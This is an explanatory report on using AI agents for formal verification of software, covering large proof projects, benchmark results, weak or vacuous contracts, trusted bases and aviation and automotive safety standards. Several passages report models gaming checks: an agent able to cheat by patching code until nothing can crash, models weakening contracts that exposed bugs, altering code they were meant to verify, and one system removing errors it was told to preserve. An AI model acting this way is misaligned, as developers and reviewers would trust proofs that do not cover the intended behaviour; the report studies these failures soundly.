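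2. Software combines that program with a formal model of the processor and of Linux to generate the statement to prove. The statement is that the program ends normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, whatever the modelled operating system does.
3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched program, and the agent proves that.

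In the last step, the agent can cheat by patching the program so heavily that it no longer does anything that could crash. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

They applied the method to 239 harnesses. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at around 180 million lines. No person could review that much, but nobody has to because the kernel checks it. Generating it still takes a lot of computing, and Lim and colleagues say the token cost is one of the things that must come down before verification can become routine.

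The work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the bugs appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to produce. A 64 MB input has more than 500 million bits, so random testing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, while a proof by induction covers them all.

The absence of crashes is a weak property, though some harnesses also check others, such as that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. OpenNET describes two stronger results from the same project. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. On 1.7 million randomly generated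 programs, it agreed with the standard Python interpreter 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

### AlphaProof Code

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code on 10 November 2026. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that its agents proved the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, down to the level of machine instructions. That level matters because a coding error can break a sound protocol. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's entire software library.

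Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the agents worked for four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and only about 1% of the resulting code needed their review. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof's length at more than three million lines of Lean, while the two news reports put it at more than six million.

DeepMind also restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed, using a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is better evidence of a flaw than a failure to prove the code secure, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough at finding proofs. Two bugs are too few to estimate how often the system would find such flaws.

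### Why large projects can succeed where benchmark scores are low

Agents can verify Signal's cryptography, yet models have failed most of the short exercises in some benchmarks. Differences in both the models and the tasks help explain this gap. The 8.7% on CLEVER came from a model that was well over a year old when the two projects appeared, and the specialised provers that Mandiga and Li tested are small.

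In both projects, the model didn't have to work out what the user wanted. Anthropic and Theorem generated each statement mechanically from a harness that a developer had written, and DeepMind's experts chose the properties. VeriCodeBench gives that job to the model, whose contracts were a major bottleneck. Lim and colleagues argue that the difficulty has moved from proving things to deciding what to prove. Their main criticism of the fuzz-test proofs is that a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library, so the theorem covers only that way of using it.

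The strength of the property also matters. The faulty largest-element function never crashes on any list of integers that fits in memory, so an agent could prove that it doesn't crash without considering what the right answer is. The correct version reads the first element, so it crashes on an empty list. If a harness passed in lists of every length, the agent would therefore prove the faulty version crash-free and report a bug in the correct one. Benchmarks such as CLEVER and Verina require the full relation between input and output, which usually takes task-specific invariants to prove. A weak property can still take a lot of work to prove for a large program, as the 600,000-line proofs show, but much of that work is repetitive and suits an agent that can run for a long time.

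Benchmarks and verification projects have budgets that differ by orders of magnitude. A benchmark may allow five samples or ten minutes per task, whereas DeepMind's agents had four weeks for one target. Project teams can also choose what to verify. Anthropic's agents could repair code that turned out to be wrong, whereas a model asked to prove a fixed program correct cannot succeed if the program has a bug.

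Tan's thesis from May 2026 tested an agent on similar material, a benchmark drawn from the verification of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The preliminary results were weak, which Tan attributes partly to the agent's difficulty in judging whether it was making progress and in choosing its tools. Six months later, DeepMind's agents completed a proof about Signal's compiled code. The comparison is rough because DeepMind used a different model and far more computing, and had experts set the goals.

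## What can still be wrong with code that a formal verifier accepts?

A program that a formal verifier accepts can still be wrong if its contract is too weak or specifies the wrong behavior, or if the verifier's assumptions about the programming language or the machine are false. *Specification fidelity* is how well a contract captures what the user wanted. A verifier can't measure this because it receives only the contract and the code.

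Leaving out one clause can be enough to let a useless program through. Without "the result is in the list", this Dafny function for the largest-element task verifies:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[j] <= best
{
  best := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant best >= 0
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
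  {
    best := best + (if a[i] < 0 then -a[i] else a[i]);
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The function adds up the absolute values of the elements, so it returns 15 for [5, 3, 7]. That total always satisfies the remaining clause, which requires only that the result be at least as large as every element.

### Contracts that require nothing

A *vacuous specification* is a contract that every program satisfies. Either no input can meet its precondition, so no program can violate it, or its postcondition is missing or always true. For example, if the precondition requires a list to be both empty and non-empty, a function that always returns 17 will verify.

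An impossible precondition can be hard to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of systems that translate mathematical reasoning into formal statements. The step to translate was deliberately wrong. It said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, but the right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 × 3^x. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, copied both equations into a Lean theorem but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is true and Lean would accept a proof of it.

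In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten Dafny programs for each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, following another team's published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two harder benchmarks, the share with such a reference was 2.7% and 2.3%.

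The method's prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example has no postcondition and puts the expected outputs in "expect" statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny still proved useful properties such as termination, but not that the outputs were correct. At most 1,270 of the 1,625 accepted programs passed the HumanEval+ tests, so at least 355 (about 22%) failed.

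Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. A postcondition such as "the result equals 2 × x" can fully specify what the user wants without referring to a separate definition, while one that refers to a definition that is always true passes their check but doesn't constrain the output. The 94.7% is better evidence of how many contracts left the output unconstrained.

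A verifier can detect a vacuous contract if asked to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues ran both checks on 7,081 files that Verus had accepted and flagged 104 (1.5%). This rate is much lower than in Vempaty and colleagues' experiment, probably because every method in *VerusEval* asked the model for a contract. These checks don't catch a contract that is merely weak. For example, the contract that the sum of absolute values satisfies isn't vacuous, because it rules out returning 4 for [5, 3, 7].

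### Contracts that require the wrong thing

Wrong contracts were far more common in *VerusEval* than vacuous ones. Five models, using four methods, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 tasks. Wang and colleagues checked each accepted file for vacuity, ran its contract on sample inputs and outputs, and compared it logically with a reference contract. Of the accepted files, 42.3% passed all three checks, 53.5% failed at least one, and the rest had checks that did not finish.

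Some of those flags are weak evidence that a contract is faulty. The researchers had a counterexample or a proof of vacuity for 44.7% of the flagged files, or about 24% of all accepted files. Most of the others were flagged only because Verus couldn't prove that the contract matched the reference, which can happen even when the two are equivalent. If the references are right, the share of faulty contracts is probably somewhere between 24% and 54%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, were well behind the best models by late 2026.

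A method can get a higher acceptance rate by writing looser contracts. When both methods used GPT-4o, the verifier Verus accepted 77.0% of the files from AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus contracts had a postcondition that was always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

Generating many candidates makes this worse if each one comes with its own contract. Suppose 90% of a model's attempts at the largest-element task have the full contract, and 5% of these verify. The other 10% leave out the membership clause, and half of these verify because there is less to prove. Then 4.5% of all attempts verify with the full contract and 5% with the weaker one, so a system that returns the first accepted program returns one with the weaker contract more than half the time.

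### Contracts written beside faulty code

A model that writes a contract for existing code may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. For the faulty largest-element function, it might write a contract that the function meets, requiring only that no element exceed the result and that the result be 0 or in the list.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave three models the prose requirement for a competition problem and a human-written C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote contracts and proof hints, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against them. The table gives the shares of the 500 correct programs and the 903 wrong ones that Frama-C accepted. The last column gives the precision ceiling from the earlier formula,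 assuming that 30% of candidates are correct.

| Model | Correct programs accepted (%) | Wrong programs accepted (%) | Precision ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2 | 3.7 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6 | 7.6 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6 | 9.2 | 41 |

In 111 of the 185 cases where the verifier accepted an incorrect program, the contract repeated the program's mistake. In the other 74, the contract was too weak to expose the mistake. The ceiling would be 100% if every task had a complete and correct contract. A formal verifier therefore loses its main advantage for filtering candidate programs if a model writes the contract while looking at the code.

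Even when the verifier rejects a wrong program, the contract may be wrong. Each model wrote a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The verifier rejected many of the others because the contract contained a syntax error or an incorrect requirement. These findings rely on an automatic classification that agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

Asking a model for a verdict worked better in this study. HoarePrompt, an earlier method, has a model describe in prose what is true at each point in a program and then judge whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the same programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of about 85% under the same assumption. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current models may do better with either method.

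Working out the precondition and postcondition before looking at the code did little to help models write faithful contracts for wrong programs. Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models derive both from the prose alone and then complete the contract with the code in view, and the number of faithful contracts rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Letting the models revise the contracts in response to the verifier's messages raised the number to 799, but the number from GPT-5.5 fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed proof can mean that the code is wrong, and a model that responds by rewriting the contract may remove the clause that exposed the bug.

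### Running a contract on good and bad outputs

A contract should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and a computer can often check this by running the contract on examples. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, built a benchmark of 581 tasks this way. An agent reads a problem from the competition site Codeforces and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. The grader turns both into executable code and tests them on four kinds of case:

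- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject

Many of the bad cases come from "hacks", inputs that competitors write to break each other's solutions. One example task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A postcondition fails if it checks only that the number is at the returned position, because it accepts the position of a later copy. A precondition that requires every element to be larger than the one before also fails, because it rejects lists with repeated numbers.

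For 77.8% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a contract that passed every case. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the cases had included only valid inputs and correct outputs.

A model can write a correct program for a task but get the contract wrong. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of the 187 tasks for which it had written a wrong contract. Verified code can have the same problem, which matters to a developer who relies on the proof. In the *Verified but Vacuous* study, the researchers' system produced 1,316 verified Rust programs that passed their hidden tests on one benchmark, but only 535 (41%) also passed the checks on the contract, which included running the postcondition on good and bad outputs.

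Some researchers test contracts with proofs instead of running them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had models write contracts in Rocq for HumanEval tasks. A contract passed if a model could prove that the contract accepted every correct example and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 28%. But when human experts wrote the contracts, the same model could prove for only 30% of them that they accepted every correct example. The low score therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the contracts.

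Examples can expose a bad contract but can't show that a contract is right. In *VerusEval*, 4,749 accepted files passed every available case, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of their contracts equivalent to the reference. The choice of bad outputs matters as much as their number. Suppose a contract for finding a list's maximum requires the result to be at least as large as every element, but omits the clause requiring it to be in the list. For the list [5, 3, 7], outputs of 5 and 6 would not reveal the omission because the contract already rejects both, while an output of 8 would reveal it because the contract wrongly accepts it.

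Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they altered 943 contracts to see which changes their test cases would catch. The cases caught 82%. In one task, they deleted the requirement that a number N be positive, but the altered precondition still rejected every invalid input in the suite because each one also broke the rule that the list must have N elements.

### Comparing with a reference contract

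A logical comparison covers every input. Let P₀ and Q₀ be the precondition and postcondition of a trusted reference contract, and P and Q those of the model's contract. Wang and colleagues ask Verus to prove four implications:

1. P₀ implies P: the model's contract allows every input that the reference allows.
2. Q implies Q₀: it rules out every output that the reference rules out.
3. P implies P₀: it allows no additional inputs.
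4. Q₀ implies Q: it rules out no additional outputs.

If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent. Only the second fails for the contract without the membership clause, because the output 15 on input [5, 3, 7] satisfies Q but not Q₀. The first two matter most for safety, because together they guarantee that any program meeting the model's contract also meets the reference.

The comparison needs a reference, which few developers have, and the reference can be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 references because they looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. Of these, 20 left out a guarantee, 7 stated a condition wrongly, 6 were vacuous and 3 were meant to express something that a Verus contract can't. The defect rate among all 762 is probably much lower.

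One of the 36 was the contract for finding the smallest element of an array. It did not require the result to be in the array, the same omission as in the University of Utah's Dafny file. According to a comment in the code, the clause was lost in translation from Dafny. Eleven accepted files, from five models, included the missing clause, and the comparison had flagged all of them for disagreeing with the reference. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 contracts equivalent to it. The last one failed because the comparison covers postconditions on all inputs, including the empty arrays that the precondition excludes.

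### Checking prose, contract and code against each other

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to work without a reference. It takes a program, its contract and a prose description, and checks each pair for consistency in both directions, which makes six checks. Dafny does one of them, checking that the code meets the contract. For each of the other five, GPT-4 tries to rebuild one of the three from another alone, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares code by running both versions on five inputs, contracts by having Dafny try to prove them equivalent, and prose by asking GPT-4 whether the two descriptions mean the same thing.

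Suppose the contract for the largest-element task lacks the membership clause but the prose description is right. Dafny accepts the code, and a description that GPT-4 wrote from the contract would omit the clause too. Given only the original prose, GPT-4 writes a contract with both clauses. Dafny can't prove that contract equivalent to the original one, so Clover rejects the whole set.

Clover accepted 45 of 60 textbook programs when each check had one attempt, and 52 when each had ten. The researchers also made four faulty versions of each program by altering the code, contract or prose so that Dafny would still accept the result. Clover rejected all 240. Of 33 programs from another dataset, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected 9, of which 6 had real faults.

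The check that rebuilds the contract from the prose worked best on weakened contracts, rejecting all 60. Rebuilding the code from the contract rejected only 26, probably because GPT-4 could often guess what the function was for. With ten attempts, it rejected only 16, since a single success was enough to pass. Extra attempts make each check more likely to accept faulty versions as well as correct ones.

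The method rejected every planted fault in 60 short programs, but that doesn't show that it would rarely accept faulty code in practice. Five inputs are too few to compare most programs, and Sun, Sheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked details that appeared in only one of the two descriptions. The method also requires a prose description that determines a single correct output for every input. If the user's description is wrong, as in the experiments that added a false sentence to the task, the description, contract and code can all agree and still be wrong.

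### Models and people as judges of contracts

A developer can also show a model the prose and the contract and ask whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own contracts. It approved 49 of the 191 contracts that compiled but failed at least one test case, a false acceptance rate of about 26%. Farrag measured a far lower rate, about 1%, for newer models judging buggy programs, though GPT-5.3 Codex was reviewing its own mistakes.

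In *VerusEval*, a judge that compared each accepted contract with the code gave an average consistency score of 0.93 out of 1. When the same model compared the contracts with the references, the average was 0.78, and Verus could prove only 47% of the contracts equivalent to the references. A judge that infers the intended behaviour from the code can mistake a bug for intended behaviour, as can a model that writes the contract from the code.

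Swapping two phrases can completely change the meaning of a formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains a maximum. The correct version is that there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). If a translator swaps the phrases, the statement becomes that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is true of any function because x can equal y. Lean accepts both statements and can prove both.

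Careful review is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and cross-check contracts for HumanEval's 164 short tasks. Reviewers can save effort by combining the methods. A vacuity check takes almost no work, and a wrong output that the contract accepts is much easier to understand than a page of logic.

### When the formal model is not the program

Many proofs are about a simplified model of a system instead of its code. Engineers often write these models in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. A tool then searches the model's states for one that violates a required property. If the model leaves out something the real system does, the search can miss a bug.

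*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write accurate TLA+ models of eleven real systems, including locks from an operating system and Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data consistent across several machines. The grader checks in turn that the TLA+ is valid, runs, conforms to the code and satisfies required properties, or *invariants*, such as that no two threads hold the same lock at the same time.

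The benchmark tests conformance by checking the TLA+ model against records of what the real system does. In the current version, each recorded step has the state before, an action and the state after, and the grader checks whether the TLA+ model allows that action to lead from the first state to the second. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a 2026 SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, reports that leading LLMs scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

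The models often reproduced a textbook. When the developers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, it wrote something close to the published description of Raft, the algorithm on which Etcd is based, with very little that was specific to Etcd. Claude Sonnet made two revealing mistakes with ZooKeeper, another system that coordinates several machines:

- In the real code, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Sonnet's version kept both, so it could reach vote counts that the real system never has.
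- A real server that receives a message from a later election round first updates its own round number and then processes the message. Sonnet's version refused such messages, which removed states that the real system enters in every election.

The second kind of mistake is more dangerous for verification, because a bug in the missing states would go unnoticed.

These scores describe language models working without much help. The SIGOPS article reports that Specula, an agent the same team is building for this work, has full marks for conformance and invariants on the current tasks. Even full marks apply only to the behaviour in the recordings. In one run, the recordings never included one of a lock's operations, so the benchmark could not check it. *SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review that shares the benchmark's name, also objects that most of the benchmark's distributed systems solve variants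 of a single problem, getting several machines to agree.

A model can also fix a bug while translating code into the verifier's language. If it translates the faulty largest-element function from Python into Dafny and changes the starting value from 0 to the first element, the Dafny version verifies but the Python program is still wrong. Experiments in mathematics have found this kind of repair. *FaithformBench* introduced errors into correct reasoning steps and gave the altered steps to eight translation systems. The four systems trained specifically for translation often turned a wrong step into a true statement, while general-purpose models did so much less often.

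*LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, shows one way a formal statement can come to misrepresent the original. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean wouldn't compile the statement as written, so the system kept revising it until it compiled, which removed the error, even though it had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

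Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend translating code with a conventional program that follows fixed rules. Correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. A check that takes less work is to run the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare their outputs. For the largest-element function, a list of negative numbers would reveal the altered starting value, if the inputs include one.

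### What a proof takes on trust

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. It includes the contract, the formal description of the programming language or processor, and the software that checks the proof. If the proof is about source code, it also includes the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions.

Code that a verifier accepts may contain assumptions that nobody has proved. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a programmer can bypass verification in Dafny by marking a statement as an axiom, which Dafny accepts without proof, or by using another marker that tells it to skip a proof. A text search finds these markers easily, but a reviewer still has to decide whether each remaining assumption is true.

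A model may also change the code or specification it is supposed to verify. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, gave models 303 C functions and asked for the annotations that VeriFast, a C verifier, needs for a proof. The models preserved the behaviour of the code in 91% of cases and the meaning of the contracts in 92%. In the rest, a successful proof could have been about a different program or requirement. Comparing the files from before and after the model's attempt exposes such changes.

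Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic and Theorem did, removes the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base. Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), counts this as real progress but calls the remaining base "still huge", because it includes formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Such descriptions can be incomplete. The verified compiler CompCert used a description of the PowerPC processor that lacked a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist on the real chip (Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011).

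### What should "formally verified" mean?

Keles wants people to say which properties of their software they have verified and what they took on trust, instead of calling it "formally verified". A proof covers every input, so one mistake in anything taken on trust can undermine all of it. Anyone can check a bug report, which covers only one input, by running the program. Keles notes that CompCert and the seL4 microkernel had bugs even though experts had reviewed both closely and staked their reputations on them. Agents now produce far more proofs than such experts can review.

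Still, in several verified systems, proofs have greatly narrowed down where bugs can be, though they have not eliminated them. The same 2011 study tested compilers with randomly generated C programs and found bugs in every compiler. In CompCert, the bugs were in parts that no proof covered or in the description of the processor. After the developers fixed them, tests using about six years of computing time found no further case in which CompCert compiled a program wrongly. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the verified protocols.

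Experts had written the contracts in both studies over years, so we can infer little from them about contracts that a model writes in minutes. Tolmach and Klaus call the sceptics "half right" for this reason. The two object to proofs about formal models that nobody has checked, against specifications that nobody has reviewed, but they also consider AI combined with formal methods an excellent way to find bugs. They cite the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of proposed fixes. Even if the formal model was inaccurate, a developer can confirm a bug found this way in the code itself, but cannot confirm the conclusion of a successful proof as easily.

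The remaining errors are easier to inspect when the contract is short compared with the code. Anyone who knows the notation can see that the contract at the start of this section lets the function return 15 for [5, 3, 7]. Large systems are harder to inspect. In DeepMind's Signal project, the roughly 1% that experts had to review was still at least 30,000 lines. Parts of a program that people judge by taste, such as its user interface, have no complete contract to inspect. Keles argues that a proof can establish particular properties of these parts, but never their overall correctness.

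## What does safety-critical software require?

Software is *safety-critical* if its failure could kill or injure people, as with flight controls, brakes or a reactor's emergency shutdown. Companies that build it usually follow a standard and have to convince an outside authority or assessor that they did. The main standards were written before language models could write code, but they mostly require evidence about the program and the checks on it, so they also apply to programs that a model wrote.

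The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, from 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (none). Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. For 30 of the Level A objectives, the person who checks the work can't be the one who did it.

### Requirements and coverage

DO-178C requires *traceability*, a recorded link from each requirement to the code and tests that deal with it, and back again. Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024), in *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, give an example from the truck maker Scania, which works to a different standard but links its requirements in a similar way:

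- High-level requirement: if there is a brake light request, the truck's lights shall be activated.
- Low-level requirement: if the truck is in normal operation or in an emergency state with limited functions, and the supply voltage is not low, the brake lights should be enabled.
- Formal version: (state = normal or state = limited emergency) and voltage ≠ low ⇒ brake lights enabled.

A reviewer can compare the three and see that the lower two omit the brake light request. The formal version also specifies only when the lights must be on, so a program that never turns them off would satisfy it. The module's 16 other formal requirements may close these gaps, but someone has to check whether they do.

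*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), which means that the tests must show each condition changing the decision's outcome by itself. If the brake light rule had only two conditions, three tests would be enough:

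| Test | State is normal | Voltage is not low | Lights enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the state, and tests 1 and 3 only in the voltage. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, although the voltage is not low in either. A decision with n separate conditions typically needs n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2^n.

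Tests must be based on the requirements, and coverage figures then show which code the tests missed. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes Level B tests of code generated by the design tool Simulink. In one file, the tests reached only 62% of statements and 39% of branches, partly because they never used some support functions Simulink had added. Code that no test reaches may need another test, or it may do something the requirements don't call for.

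Full coverage is still weak evidence that a program is correct. The faulty largest-element function has a loop and one condition, x > best. The single test [5, 3, 7] runs every line and makes that condition both true and false, so it achieves MC/DC, yet the function passes despite its fault. A model that writes tests just to raise coverage can easily produce a suite like this.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Developers must also justify every assumption and still test the software on the real hardware. An AI model used as a verifier can't meet the soundness condition, however accurate it is on average.

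### Tools whose output nobody checks

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that developers who want to rely on a tool without fully checking its output by hand must *qualify* it under a companion document, DO-330. DO-330 has five qualification levels. A code generator for Level A software must meet the strictest level, which is about as demanding as Level A itself, because the generator can put a fault into the aircraft. A checking tool can only miss a fault, so it must meet one of the two least strict levels.

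Developers can use an unqualified model to write code if they verify all the code by other means. If they want to skip a review or a test because a model approved the code, that model must be qualified.

Even formal verifiers have to be qualified. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the formal verifier of that name, says DO-330 would require a document defining what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities might need qualifying again. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a qualified tool can be reused without further work only if its version, requirements, operating environment, qualification level and supporting records are all unchanged. If the tool changes, the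 developer has to analyse which parts of the earlier qualification still hold.

A hosted language model that its supplier updates every few weeks would fail these conditions. A developer could instead keep a fixed copy of an open model and remove the randomness from its answers, so that it gives the same verdict on the same program every time. That verdict could still be wrong, and nobody can list in advance which programs the model will misjudge.

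IEC 61508, which covers industrial systems in general, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles, follow similar logic. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and ISO 26262 has levels from A to D. Both recommend MC/DC most strongly at the top level. Under ISO 26262, the developer considers whether a tool's error could affect safety and how likely other steps are to catch it. The tool needs no qualification if they are very likely to do so. IEC 61508 distinguishes tools that can put a fault into the running code from tools that can only fail to find one.

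Conventional code generators translate a diagram of a control system into C by fixed rules. According to MISRA (2025), a consortium that publishes coding rules for embedded software, ISO 26262 requires this code to undergo *back-to-back testing*, in which engineers run the diagram and the generated code on the same test cases and compare the results. When a language model writes code from prose, engineers have no diagram to compare it with, though an executable contract could serve a similar purpose.

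### What regulators have said about AI tools

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, applied the same principle to AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk. The paper is about AI tools in general, but a model that approves code in place of a reviewer falls under the second rule.

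How to qualify such a tool is much less clear. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover systems trained by supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and generative AI is to follow, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, list two more documents in progress: ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard that was due by the end of 2026.

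*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), from the same workshop, argues that probabilistic results fit badly with a qualification process built on predictability. Charrier, an engineer at Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, also asks whether anyone can estimate a tool's false positives and false negatives, and concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. EASA's paper warns that having a human in the loop is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. If a reviewer approves whatever the model approves, the developer is still relying on an unqualified tool.

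Parasoft sells tools for checking compliance with MISRA's coding rules for cars. It reports that MISRA relaxes some advisory rules for conventional code generators but holds code from language models to the same standard as human-written code, with static analysis, peer review and unit tests.

### Three billion hours

A developer might hope to skip all this and simply run the software until its reliability is obvious. As with random tests, a program with failure rate r passes m independent trials with probability (1 − r)^m. To find the highest r that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this to 0.05:

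m × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3/m

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the program fails at most about three times in a thousand. The same rule works for hours of operation. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is less than one per billion hours (10^-9 per hour), and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,300 hours a year each would take about 900 years to accumulate that many.

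In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait for one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the average wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy being tested and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered whether developers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% by the sixth bug. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system.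 After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

The argument applies only to very low failure rates. Showing that an emergency shutdown system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is practical if each takes a few seconds. This kind of testing is not practical for a flight-control program, because it reads its inputs ten or more times a second.

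Littlewood and Strigini put the problem in terms of belief. For someone who starts with no opinion about a program, t₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

that it will run for another t hours without one. A thousand good hours therefore make the next thousand a coin toss. Anyone who is much more confident than that must have brought the confidence from elsewhere, such as the developer's record. Records help less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed again. A model that had written 98 dependable modules in a row would have a 99% chance with the next one, as long as the next job resembled the earlier ones.

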